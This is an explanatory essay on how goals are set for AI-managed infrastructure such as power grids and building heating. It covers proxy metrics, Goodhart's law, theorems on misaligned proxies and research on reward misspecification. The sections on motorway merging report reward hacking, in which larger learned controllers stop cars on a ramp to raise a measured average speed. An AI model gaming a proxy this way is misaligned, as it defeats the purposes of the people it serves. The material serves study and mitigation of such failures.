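# Specifying objectives for AI-managed infrastructure: users' purposes and proxy metrics

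## What AI-managed infrastructure is and how it is given goals

AI-managed infrastructure is shared infrastructure, such as a power grid, a building's heating or a city's traffic signals, in which software does part of the forecasting, planning or switching that people once did by hand. Somebody has to give the software a goal in a form that a computer can score. Suppose a landlord installs software to run the electric heat pumps in a block of 200 flats and sets it to keep the block's electricity bill as low as possible. On a January evening, when power is expensive, the software turns most of the pumps down from five o'clock until eight. The landlord sees a lower bill on the screen, but by seven the top-floor flats, which lose heat fastest, are at 14°C.

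The residents wanted a warm home that they could afford to heat. This was the system's purpose, meaning what the people it serves want from it. The bill is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the purpose. The software did what it was set up to do, which did not include keeping homes warm. Some proxy is unavoidable, since no computer can take "a warm home" as an input. Readings from a thermometer in every hallway would be a better proxy than the bill, though they would miss a draughty bedroom.

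### From data to customer

Most systems of this sort pass information from data to a forecast, then to an optimiser, a controller and finally a customer. A person has chosen what to measure at every step.

In the block of flats, the data come from meters that record how much electricity each flat uses every half-hour. The landlord bought electricity meters, so the data don't include temperatures. A forecasting model uses the meter records and the weather forecast to predict tomorrow's demand. Its developer trained it to minimise the forecast loss, a formula for measuring its errors. The choice of formula determines whether one large error on a freezing night counts for more than thirty small errors on mild nights. The forecast then goes to the optimiser, a program that searches possible schedules for the one with the best score. The landlord chose the bill as the score, so the optimiser looks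 for the schedule with the lowest bill. The controller carries out the schedule by sending signals to the pumps and adjusting them as conditions change. An engineer has decided which reading it aims for and how large a deviation triggers an alarm.

The operator learns how the customer feels only from what it counts, which might be complaints or the number of residents who opt out. The meters also record the low consumption of that cold evening, and the developer trains next year's model on those records.

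### How a power grid works

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, because the wires store no energy. If customers draw more than the power stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. If the frequency drops far enough, protective equipment starts to disconnect generators, which worsens the shortage. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, keeps about 1,250 generating units in balance with the demand of more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). An organization that runs a high-voltage grid in this way is called a transmission system operator or, in the United States, usually an independent system operator or a regional transmission organization.

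A grid can be in trouble even when total supply matches total demand, because the power still has to get from where it is generated to where it is used. A line that carries too much current heats up, expands and sags, and if nobody intervenes, automatic equipment disconnects it. Congestion occurs when more power would flow through a line than it can safely carry. It is chronic in Britain, where much of the wind power is in the north, most of the demand is in the south and few routes connect them. *Network Topology Optimisation*, by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid, puts the cost of balancing the system in 2023/24 at £2,506 million.

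Operators also plan for equipment failures. Under N-1 security, the grid must survive the loss of any single component. For example, two identical lines side by side that can each carry 500 megawatts could together carry 1,000, but an operator who follows the rule sends at most 500, so that either line can take the whole flow if the other fails. Congestion can therefore arise while every line is running well below its limit, because operators must also keep the flows that would follow a failure within limits.

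When congestion threatens, the cheapest remedy is often to open or close switches so that power takes a different route. Operators can also use redispatch, which means having one power station produce less and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, produce more. *Trusted-AI for the Energy Transition* (Renault, 2026) describes redispatch as very costly and widely used. Operators can also draw on batteries or limit consumption. As a last resort, they can shed load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

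Engineers in a control room make the choice. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, some of whom work for the French operator RTE or the Dutch operator TenneT, describe the process in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. An engineer thinks of a remedy, tests it in a simulation, and tries another if it fails, with little help from automated assistants. Each remedy must also be started early enough to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect in fifteen minutes and a power station needs ten to change its output, the engineer has five minutes to decide.

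### Objectives, limits and rewards

Engineers usually write a system's goal in one line:

choose action *a* to minimise *J*(*a*) subject to *g*(*a*) ≤ 0

*J* is the objective function, the formula whose value the system tries to minimise (or maximise, depending on how the engineer writes it). The condition on *g* is a constraint, a limit that the system must respect even if doing so worsens its objective. In the block of flats, *a* is the evening's schedule for the pumps. *J* is the electricity bill and *g* might be the block's total draw minus what its supply cable can carry, so neither includes temperature.

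The landlord could write the 18°C minimum as a constraint or as part of *J*. The constraint would be "18 minus the temperature of the coldest flat must not exceed zero", and the program could then choose no schedule that let a flat fall below 18°C, however much money that saved. As part of *J*, the minimum might be a charge of £1 for each degree below 18°C, per flat per hour. The program would then let a flat fall two degrees short for an hour whenever that saved more than £2.

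In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and its objective is a reward function. This function produces a number after each action, and the system comes to favour the actions that bring the largest total over time.

On a real grid, *J* can measure many different things. NESO discusses topology optimisation, the automated search for the best arrangement of a grid's switches. A developer can have the software minimise overloaded lines, voltage violations or total system cost, and can add a secondary aim, such as using as few switching actions as possible. If the formula combines two aims, someone has to weight them, and NESO treats the weights as a subjective judgement about each aim's relative importance. Developers also tend to leave many safety limits out of the search and check them afterwards, which keeps the formula simple but means the best-scoring answer can be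 unusable.

In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered utilities to report their uses of AI. It defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", as quoted in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

### Four kinds of automation

Fixed-rule automation takes a set action when a reading passes a threshold. A thermostat works this way, and so does the relay that disconnects an overloaded line. Anyone can read the goal from the threshold, but a rule catches only the cases its author anticipated. ERCOT has relied on rules to find errors in its market prices. Most of these errors came from faulty input data, and ERCOT admits that some could go unnoticed for more than six months.

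In mathematical optimisation, a program searches for the action that gives the best value of *J* within the limits. The standard example is economic dispatch, the calculation of which power stations should run to meet demand at the lowest cost. According to Renault, whose firm Artelys builds such models, a single dispatch problem is a linear program with millions of variables and constraints, and a planning study solves a few thousand of these problems in a few hours on a machine with 192 processor cores. No person can check that many combinations, so a flaw in the formula may show only in the results.

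Machine-learned forecasting fits a model to past data. Its goal is set by a loss function, which measures forecast error. ERCOT has deployed tools that predict how much charge batteries in Texas will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts range from two hours ahead in five-minute steps to a week ahead in hourly steps. Most of them average the predictions of several models, with a separate neural network for some kinds of extreme weather. Forecast errors affect customers only through the people and programs that act on the forecasts.

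Learned control systems also choose the actions. Engineers train a reinforcement learner on a simulated grid until it has a policy, a way of choosing an action in each situation. A trained policy produces an answer far faster than a full calculation. The engineers write the reward function, but the policy is a mass of numbers, so they have to test it to find out what behaviour the reward has produced. NESO lists fragility when the network changes and difficulty with several objectives at once among the drawbacks of learning methods. ERCOT lists reinforcement learning for congestion, batteries and frequency control as a possible use in the industry, but does not include it among the applications it reports running.

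A single installation often combines these methods. For example, a learned forecast may feed an optimiser, and a fixed-rule relay can interrupt the optimiser's schedule. If a flat is cold or a street is dark, any of these components may be the cause.

### What utilities use AI for in late 2026

The power industry uses AI mostly for forecasting, inspections and reading paperwork. Forecasting is the most established use, and ERCOT's tools are one example. In September, *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, plans to use AI for weather, load and financial planning in a partnership with Google. New York's utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use. According to Utility Dive, Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, also uses it in customer service and inspections,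 and the New York Power Authority has analysed drone images with it to manage vegetation.

Grid operators are also applying AI to requests to connect new power stations and large customers to the grid. PJM, the operator for a large part of the eastern United States, has deployed a tool called HyperQ that reviews applications and flags deficiencies, such as in a developer's proof of control over the site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, lists many other possible uses of AI at PJM, from planning outages to judging the health of transformers, but reports only HyperQ as already in service. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning.

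On control of the grid itself, Khan says, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Some tools do recommend switching actions. NESO found partial versions of topology optimisation in operation at 13 transmission system operators, with evidence of savings of up to $100 million, but judged that the technology had not yet got beyond test environments and limited support for control rooms. In most cases a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators. TenneT's *GridOptions tool*, which looks for changes to the grid's layout a day ahead, is an advisory tool of this kind. An advisory tool depends on its objective as much as an automatic one does, because an engineer given a shortlist of five switching plans is choosing from the five that the formula scored best.

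Assistants built on language models are at an earlier stage. At a webinar in March 2026, EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, showed one that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and another that runs engineering studies. For each study, the engineer defines the objective and approves a scope of work, the assistant sets up the simulations and drafts the report, and the engineer reviews it. Vendors are selling similar software, and Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes one product that runs the control room's analysis tools and briefs the operators. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project that includes RTE and TenneT, was still testing its code in February and planned to integrate the parts at RTE in April. In July, Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reported that the US Energy Department is funding tools for grid operations and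 real-time operator support. EM-Power's *Optimizing Grid Operation* gives a timetable proposed by the European platform ETIP SNET, with pilots through 2027 and full implementation from 2030.

Switzerland is an exception to the pattern of AI only advising operators. Swissgrid (2026), the national grid operator, uses an AI tool called the Optimizer to activate control energy fully automatically. Control energy is the reserve power that corrects mismatches between supply and demand. The Optimizer calculates how much the grid needs and always accepts the most economical tenders, while operators oversee it and check it regularly. Its task is narrow, and it only chooses among suppliers' offers, but it applies its goal of lowest cost without anyone approving each choice.

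Utilities elsewhere have practical reasons for being cautious about AI. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, were limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to reconstruct afterwards what data an AI system used and why it acted as it did. ERCOT describes much of its data as incomplete, inconsistent and difficult to access.

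### Whose purposes

People want different things from a grid. Households want affordable heat and light. A factory may care more about an uninterrupted supply than about the price. Control-room engineers want to avoid overloads and have time to think. Mussi and colleagues include a lighter workload among the objectives of an AI assistant for managing congestion. The owners of lines and power stations want a return on their investment. People who will use the grid in 2050 cannot complain yet, but they have an interest in how well today's operators maintain it and how much carbon dioxide its power stations emit.

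These wishes often conflict. A switching action that saves on redispatch also wears out equipment that the owner must eventually replace. Holding back half the capacity of two lines for N-1 security protects everyone from a blackout, but they all pay for more expensive power from elsewhere. Mussi and colleagues found similar conflicts on the railways, where extra trains carry more passengers but can make them all late, and in air traffic control, where more aircraft in a sector put more strain on the controller. Even the residents of the block of flats may disagree. If they share the bill, a limit of 18°C is too cold for a pensioner who is at home all day and a waste of money for a student who gets back at nine.

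## Why optimising a stand-in measure can defeat its purpose

In past winters a low electricity bill may have been a fair sign that a block of flats was well run, because the landlord could lower it only by sealing windows and servicing the pumps. Once software can also lower the bill by turning off the heat, a low bill is no longer a fair sign of that.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the term has become ambiguous because it covers several mechanisms, and distinguishes four of them.

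### Four ways for a measure to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a utility ranks its 500 substations by last year's outages and copies the maintenance routines of the ten best. Each record reflects both maintenance and luck, so the measure *M* equals the goal *G* plus noise, and choosing the highest *M* selects for good luck as well as good maintenance. If luck accounts for half the variation in the records, the utility should expect only half of a substation's lead over the average to come from maintenance. Every inexact measure has this problem, but the damage is usually mild, since the ten are still likely to be better maintained than average.

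Extremal Goodhart occurs when a system moves into conditions unlike those in which people observed the link between measure and goal. Turning a heat pump down for ten minutes saves money and nobody notices, because the walls hold heat. Software that turns it down for three hours on the same assumption leaves the top floor at 14°C. A measuring instrument may also fail at extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so the usual relationship between measured wind and damage no longer holds in the worst storms.

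In causal Goodhart, intervening changes the relationship between the measure and its purpose. A developer may use a good model of wind speeds to choose a site, but many turbines there will slow the wind and make the model wrong. This can happen even if the developer understood the original relationship perfectly.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Suppose a utility pays a factory for each unit of power it uses below its recent average. The factory can raise that average by running its machines harder for a week beforehand. Economists call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed them.

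### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

The landlord ran into difficulty because the bill left out warmth altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. A state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, …), and people's utility *U*(*s*) rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *s*ᵢ cannot fall below a floor *b*ᵢ. The designer gives the machine a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The machine then changes the world step by step, through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

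By Theorem 1, if the state settles at some point *s*\*, then every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its floor (*s*ₖ\* = *b*ₖ). If an ignored attribute were still above its floor, the machine could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, so the state would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content, but the same formulas can describe the flats. The building gets four scores, for low bills, a steady load on the supply cable, warm rooms and dry walls. Each score is at least 0, the squares of the scores sum to at most 100, and the residents' utility is the sum of the four scores. The building starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), a utility of 20. The landlord's meters cover only the bill and the load, so the proxy is the sum of the first two scores. Optimising the proxy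 moves the building to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.1.

The trade gets worse as it proceeds. At the start, gaining one more point on the bill means losing about one point of warmth. By (7, 7, 1, 1), which is worth 16, raising a high score takes many resources and lowering a low one frees few, so the next small gain on the bill means losing seven times as much warmth.

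Residents can lose more when the floors are lower. If a rule kept warmth and dryness at 4 or above, the software would stop at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), which is worth 19.7. The result would be worth 18.8 with floors of 3 and 14.1 with floors of 0.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which lowering the floors further can make the loss of utility arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every number *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either infeasible or worth less than *u*. If the condition holds, then for any *u*, any proxy and any attribute *k* that the proxy omits, there is a threshold *B* such that whenever *b*ₖ < *B*, fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to *u* or below. The condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee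 fails for at least one proxy.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least *u*. If the floor is low enough, the machine can still raise that score by taking a little from the ignored attribute. The highest possible score must therefore belong to a state worth less than *u*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give sufficient conditions for compactness. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, or (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ)/(∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ). Compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, if *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if the resources needed for another unit never drop below some fixed positive amount. The main idea is diminishing returns, where each extra degree of warmth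 is worth less, or takes more resources, than the one before.

A constraint on the sum of squares cannot show what happens when scores can fall below zero, because a large negative score would use up resources instead of freeing them. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical critique of these theorems, uses a constraint that works for negative scores: 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with utility *x* + *y* and a proxy that counts only *x*. The machine starts at (3, 3), worth 6. If *y* cannot fall below 0, it ends at about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. If *y* can fall to −10, which might represent a flat cold enough to make people ill, the machine gives up ten more points of *y* for less than a tenth of a point of *x*, because *x* still cannot exceed about 4.32. The result is worth about −5.7.

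### Changing the objective along the way

Both theorems assume that nobody alters the objective once the machine has started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome can be much better without this assumption. One remedy is to have the machine hold every attribute the proxy omits at its present level. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the score is then a real gain, since nothing else has changed. But the designer would have to protect many attributes, including some that nobody has thought of.

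The other remedy is for a person to check the results at regular intervals and keep the objective, replace it or switch the machine off. Checks alone are not enough, because a wasteful machine could destroy a great deal of warmth for a trivial saving before the first one. Against the worst possible machine, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which reduces the ignored attributes only as much as is necessary to raise the proxy. They prove that if the proxy for such a machine covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity, any improvement in the proxy close to the current state also improves utility.

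In the example of the flats, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2*s*ᵢ), so the attribute with the lowest score has the highest sensitivity. An operator who found the building at (7, 7, 1, 1) would make warm rooms and dry walls the new target. The operator can repeat this and improve the outcome each time, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough for the operator to update the target before it becomes unreliable. Under the model's assumptions, combining the two remedies works even better. If the operator always targets the most and least sensitive attributes and the machine holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best feasible state.

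Neth objects that to find the most sensitive attribute, the operator has to measure all of them and know how each affects utility, and a proxy was needed because those measurements were missing. Neth suggests a more modest rule, which is to run the system until things seem to be getting worse, then stop it and try to build a better proxy. The operator then needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, which a landlord could learn by calling the top floor once a week. The rule doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since things might get worse from the first day.

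### The motorway merging experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what imperfect reward functions do to reinforcement learners. They sorted the mistakes a designer can make into three kinds and illustrated each with traffic:

- **Misweighting:** the reward includes the right aims in the wrong proportions. A city that wants short journeys and low emissions might penalise hard acceleration too lightly.
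- **Ontological error:** the reward uses the wrong quantity to represent an aim, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- **Scope error:** the reward covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors only its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

Their best-known experiment used a simulated motorway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving. A neural network controlled the acceleration of a few others, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind. The true aim was to keep journeys short and acceleration gentle, but in one version the reward replaced journey time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge.

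A blocked ramp raises the average speed because the cars on the motorway greatly outnumber those on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one car is stopped on the ramp, waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 27, the average is 27, but if it keeps waiting, the average is 28.6. A stationary car can pull the average down only so far, since its speed cannot fall below zero, but its journey time grows for as long as it waits. The problem would therefore have shown up in the average journey time.

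Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. In five cases, more capable systems did worse on the true aim. In four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly and performance fell once the network passed a certain size, with little sign of this in smaller networks' results. In the traffic setting, networks that could control acceleration more finely also earned a lower true reward, while their proxy reward stayed about the same.

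These sudden changes make testing harder, because an engineer who has checked a small system cannot assume that a larger one will behave the same way. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. For the version with average speed, their three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

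### Measures that hold only for ordinary behaviour

Average speed is a reasonable proxy in ordinary traffic, because faster traffic means shorter journeys and human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found a clear positive correlation between average speed and the true reward in human-like driving on a merging task. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in the same task, although in most of their settings the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even when optimising the proxy did harm. The two merging results are compatible because the correlation depends on whose driving supplies the data.

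Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving, such as normal human driving. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definition excludes measures that were never positively correlated with the true reward. It also provides a practical threshold for failure, since an operator who ends up below it would have done better to keep the base policy.

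Their remedy is to penalise behaviour that would be unusual under the base policy. The system maximises

proxy reward − *λ*√χ², with *λ* = *σ*√(1 − *r*²)

where *σ* is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared divergence) compares how often the new policy and the base policy take each action in each situation. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does something that used to be rare. For example, suppose human drivers are stationary on the ramp 0.1% of the time. A policy that doubles this to 0.2% has a χ² of about 0.001, while one that raises it to 10% has a χ² of about 9.8. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy's gain, in units of its own spread, exceeds √((1 − *r*²)χ²), the true reward has also improved, as long as the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

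In the traffic task, where scores closer to zero are better, human-like driving had a true reward of −2,280. Training on average speed alone gave −57,380. Adding the penalty raised the score to −1,150, about half as far from zero as human-like driving and close to the −930 from training on the true reward. This somewhat overstates what an operator could expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues reported the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which an operator could not measure.

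Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, retested the method on the same task and found that the trained policy still entered situations that never arise under the base policy. This happened because a second neural network, which estimates how unusual each situation is, had received too little training. More training reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues also proposed training the policy against the worst reward function that has correlation *r* with the proxy. This gave better worst-case results than the earlier method and stayed competitive on the true reward. However, nobody knows *r* in practice, and there is no established way to choose it. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic.

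The penalty also relies on a decent base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that, with a weak base policy, correcting the proxy using simulated human preferences worked at least as well as the penalty, though its advantage in the traffic task was not statistically significant.

Designers who already know about a failure can change the reward to discourage it. *Z-Merge* (2025), a learned system for motorway merging, includes a penalty that grows as a car nears the end of the acceleration lane, to stop cars from getting stuck there. It also includes a penalty for lengthening queues in that lane or on the motorway. These penalties address blocked ramps but not failures that the designers did not foresee.

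### When a proxy is harmless

Many imperfect measures do no damage. Four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested caused no decline in the true aim. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the true reward dropped under heavy optimisation of a stand-in in 19.3% of experiments on a large set of small artificial decision problems. That figure depends on how the researchers generated the problems, so it is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

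Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why optimising a proxy can eventually reduce the true reward. They represent every possible policy as a point inside a many-sided solid. One arrow shows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest, and another shows the same for the true reward. If the angle between the arrows is less than 90°, moving along the proxy's arrow improves both at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only slide along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. A smaller angle makes this less likely. They showed that a system can avoid the drop by stopping early, if its designer knows an upper limit on the angle. In their experiments, stopping early always avoided the drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the problem.

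Theorem 2 shows harm only when the floors are low enough, and anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get would reject its compactness condition. Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some ignored attribute is now above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. If Actual Balance holds, Theorem 1 is enough to show that full optimisation will leave people worse off than when they started.

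The flats at (5, 5, 5, 5) meet this condition, since no state with warmth at 0 is worth more than 17.3. A badly run building might not meet it. If the flats start at (3, 3, 3, 3), worth 12, optimising the same crude proxy still leads to a state worth 14.1, so the residents end up better off on balance, though colder. A proxy can also be harmless because it covers what matters most. In another of Neth's examples, *x* and *y* share five units of resources and *y* is worth twice as much as *x*, so a machine that maximises *y* alone also maximises utility.

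### Whether the results reach real infrastructure

The theorems concern the end point of unlimited optimisation, and the merging experiments took place in a simulator, where stranded drivers could not call anyone to report the problem. Real infrastructure has physical limits, and much of it changes slowly. Both facts restrain an optimiser, but neither does so in every case.

Not all physical limits work in the residents' favour. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, limited resources force the machine to take from one attribute to improve another, and only the lower limits on attributes protect people. On a grid, the relays protect equipment, and none trips when a flat cools to 14°C. The flat can cool to roughly the outdoor temperature, far below what its residents can safely bear.

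Slow change helps more, because the case for updating objectives depends on people reacting faster than the system alters the world. A building takes hours to cool, so a landlord has time to step in if someone is checking the temperature. Damp walls and worn switches develop over months, but an operator may have no reading that reveals them. The software can also act quickly. A reinforcement learner may need long training before it discovers a blocked ramp, but a mathematical optimisation program can find the best-scoring schedule on its first run, so the outcome that the theorems describe for the long run could affect residents on the first cold evening.

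The risk is therefore greatest when a proxy omits something people value that competes with the measured quantities for resources and can fall a long way before anything stops it. Swissgrid's Optimizer, which buys reserve power by accepting the cheapest tenders, looks much safer by these criteria. If every tender supplies the same service, price leaves out little that matters to the people choosing between them.

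## Recorded demand as a measure of need

Even a landlord who gave the software a good objective would have to know what the residents need, and most infrastructure data record only what people used. The meters in the block of flats might show that one top-floor flat drew little power on a January night. The reading could be the same whether the resident was away, likes a cool bedroom or was afraid of the bill. Similarly, ticket records count only the people who catch the bus, so a village with no bus produces no data, however many of its residents struggle to get to work.

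### Censored demand

A measurement is censored when it shows only that the true value is at least as high as the recorded one. If a household needs *D* but can get at most *c*, because of its budget or a lack of supply, the meter records the smaller of the two, min(*D*, *c*).

Suppose each of ten flats needs 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heating a day for every degree the outdoor temperature is below 15°C. Six households can pay for all the heat they need. The other four can afford at most 15 kWh a day.

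| Outdoor temperature | Need | Recorded use | Unrecorded need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 150 kWh | 150 kWh | 0% |
| 5°C | 300 kWh | 240 kWh | 20% |
| 0°C | 450 kWh | 330 kWh | 27% |

A model trained on the recorded figures would predict 330 kWh for the next freezing day. The meters would then record 330 kWh, and the model would get a perfect score despite missing 120 kWh of need, all of it in four flats. Those four households' recorded use would also hardly rise in cold weather, so a planner might conclude that they don't mind the cold.

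Forecasters can sometimes correct for censoring. If a bike-share station ran out of bikes at nine o'clock, the operator knows that the morning's count is a minimum for demand. A standard statistical method, the Tobit model, can then use the probability that demand was at least that high. But the method requires knowing which readings hit a limit, and meters don't record whether a household stopped heating because it couldn't afford more.

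### Households that put off cooling

If poorer households ration electricity, they should start cooling their homes at higher outdoor temperatures than richer ones. Cong, Nock and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Unveiling hidden energy poverty using the energy equity gap*, using four years of meter data and a household survey from an Arizona utility. They fitted a U-shaped curve relating each household's daily electricity use to outdoor temperature, after allowing for prices, holidays and the time of year. They took the bottom of the curve, the inflection temperature, as the point at which the household starts cooling. The energy equity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest median inflection temperatures among the income groups. It ranged from 4.7 to 7.5°F (2.6 to 4.2°C), and the poorest group had the highest median in every year.

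Cong and colleagues classed a household as energy-poor if its inflection temperature was above 78°F (25.6°C), the recommended indoor setting for US government buildings. In 2015–16, 86 of 4,577 households met this definition. The usual test, spending at least 10% of income on energy, identified 141. Only three households met both definitions, which makes sense because a family that leaves the air conditioning off has a small bill.

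The Arizona data had no indoor temperatures, and the method assumes that rich and poor households find the same temperatures comfortable, so some of the gap could reflect taste. But other studies have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Inequalities across cooling and heating in households* reports a cooling gap of 3°F among 418,255 households in northern Illinois, and a gap of 6°F among 22,628 households with electric heating. JPMorganChase's *How households manage high air conditioning bills* found that in Houston, Chicago and Los Angeles, each extra unit of hot weather raised electricity payments roughly two-thirds as much for low-income households as for high-income ones, though the larger homes of high-income households probably account for part of that difference.

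Ramos Aguilera, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing disparities in air conditioning operation across Southern California*, used meter data from about 140,000 households that appeared to have air conditioning, and adjusted for home size and local heat. The poorest fifth of neighbourhoods still cooled less than the rest, although the overall correlation with income was weak. The researchers call the differences "potential" cooling gaps because people may also use fans, be out during the day or prefer warmer rooms. The differences between disadvantaged and other neighbourhoods were largest near the coast, where summers are mild. The researchers suggest that inland, where the heat is dangerous, poor households may run the air conditioning anyway and go into debt or cut other spending. If so, their meter readings would look normal and the hardship would show up only in their finances.

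### Forecast errors by social group

A model can predict recorded use well and still fail to capture need, and its predictions may be better for some groups than for others. In *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting*, Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues (2026) tested nine neural-network models on 560 London households, which a commercial classification sorts into four social categories. For forecasts a week ahead, the mean squared error was 0.22 to 0.23 for the "Affluent" category and 0.10 to 0.11 for "Adversity".

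Affluent households use more electricity, which leaves room for larger errors, so smaller errors for poorer households do not mean that they are better served. The benchmark also scores each forecast against the meter, so a family that sits in the cold every evening counts as easy to predict. For the smallest category, "Challenged", the models' errors ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, but the sample contained only seven such households, too few to show which model suits them best.

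The same benchmark covered 73 American homes, where the error was about 1.3 for town homes and 0.5 for detached houses. Kavoosighafi and colleagues attribute the differences between housing types to how much electricity each type uses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detached houses used the most. The sample included only about 15 town homes, so a few unusual households could be responsible for the higher error.

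Errors matter more when a forecast determines who gets a service. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (Zhao and Luo, 2026) reports that the richest fifth of Manhattan neighbourhoods have 22.8 bike-share stations per 10,000 residents, while the poorest fifth have 6.3. It presents FairGIN, a model that predicts demand at new stations, which have no ridership history, from their surroundings and the records of existing stations. The model's forecast loss penalises any difference in predicted demand per resident between areas above and below the city's median income.

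On 312 new stations in New York, FairGIN's average error was 2.23, compared with 2.65 for the most accurate rival. The gap between the income groups was 1.14, compared with 1.71 for the fairest rival. The fairness penalty narrowed this gap considerably, with little or no loss of accuracy. When Zhao and Luo trained a version without it, the average error differed by less than 4%, but the gap widened to 1.93 by one of their figures and 1.61 by another.

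Fairer forecasts did not produce a fair choice of sites. Zhao and Luo simulated a planner who picks the ten New York sites with the highest predicted demand. Only two were in lower-income areas, which contained 52% of the candidate sites. When they added a fixed bonus to the score of every lower-income site, the number of lower-income sites chosen rose to six. The size of that bonus is a policy decision. In a smaller test with 16 candidate stations, the same bonus filled all ten places with lower-income sites.

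In the smaller test, the model still made its worst forecasts for the places with the least data. Its average error was 0.34 for six stations in higher-income areas, 0.59 for three just below the median, 0.72 for two in poorer areas, and 1.59 for five in areas where the census had no income figure. Sixteen stations are too few to support firm conclusions.

The fairness penalty also builds in an assumption about need. It pulls the predictions for richer and poorer areas together, as if residents of both would cycle equally often given equal service. This assumption may be a reasonable starting point, but nobody has tested it.

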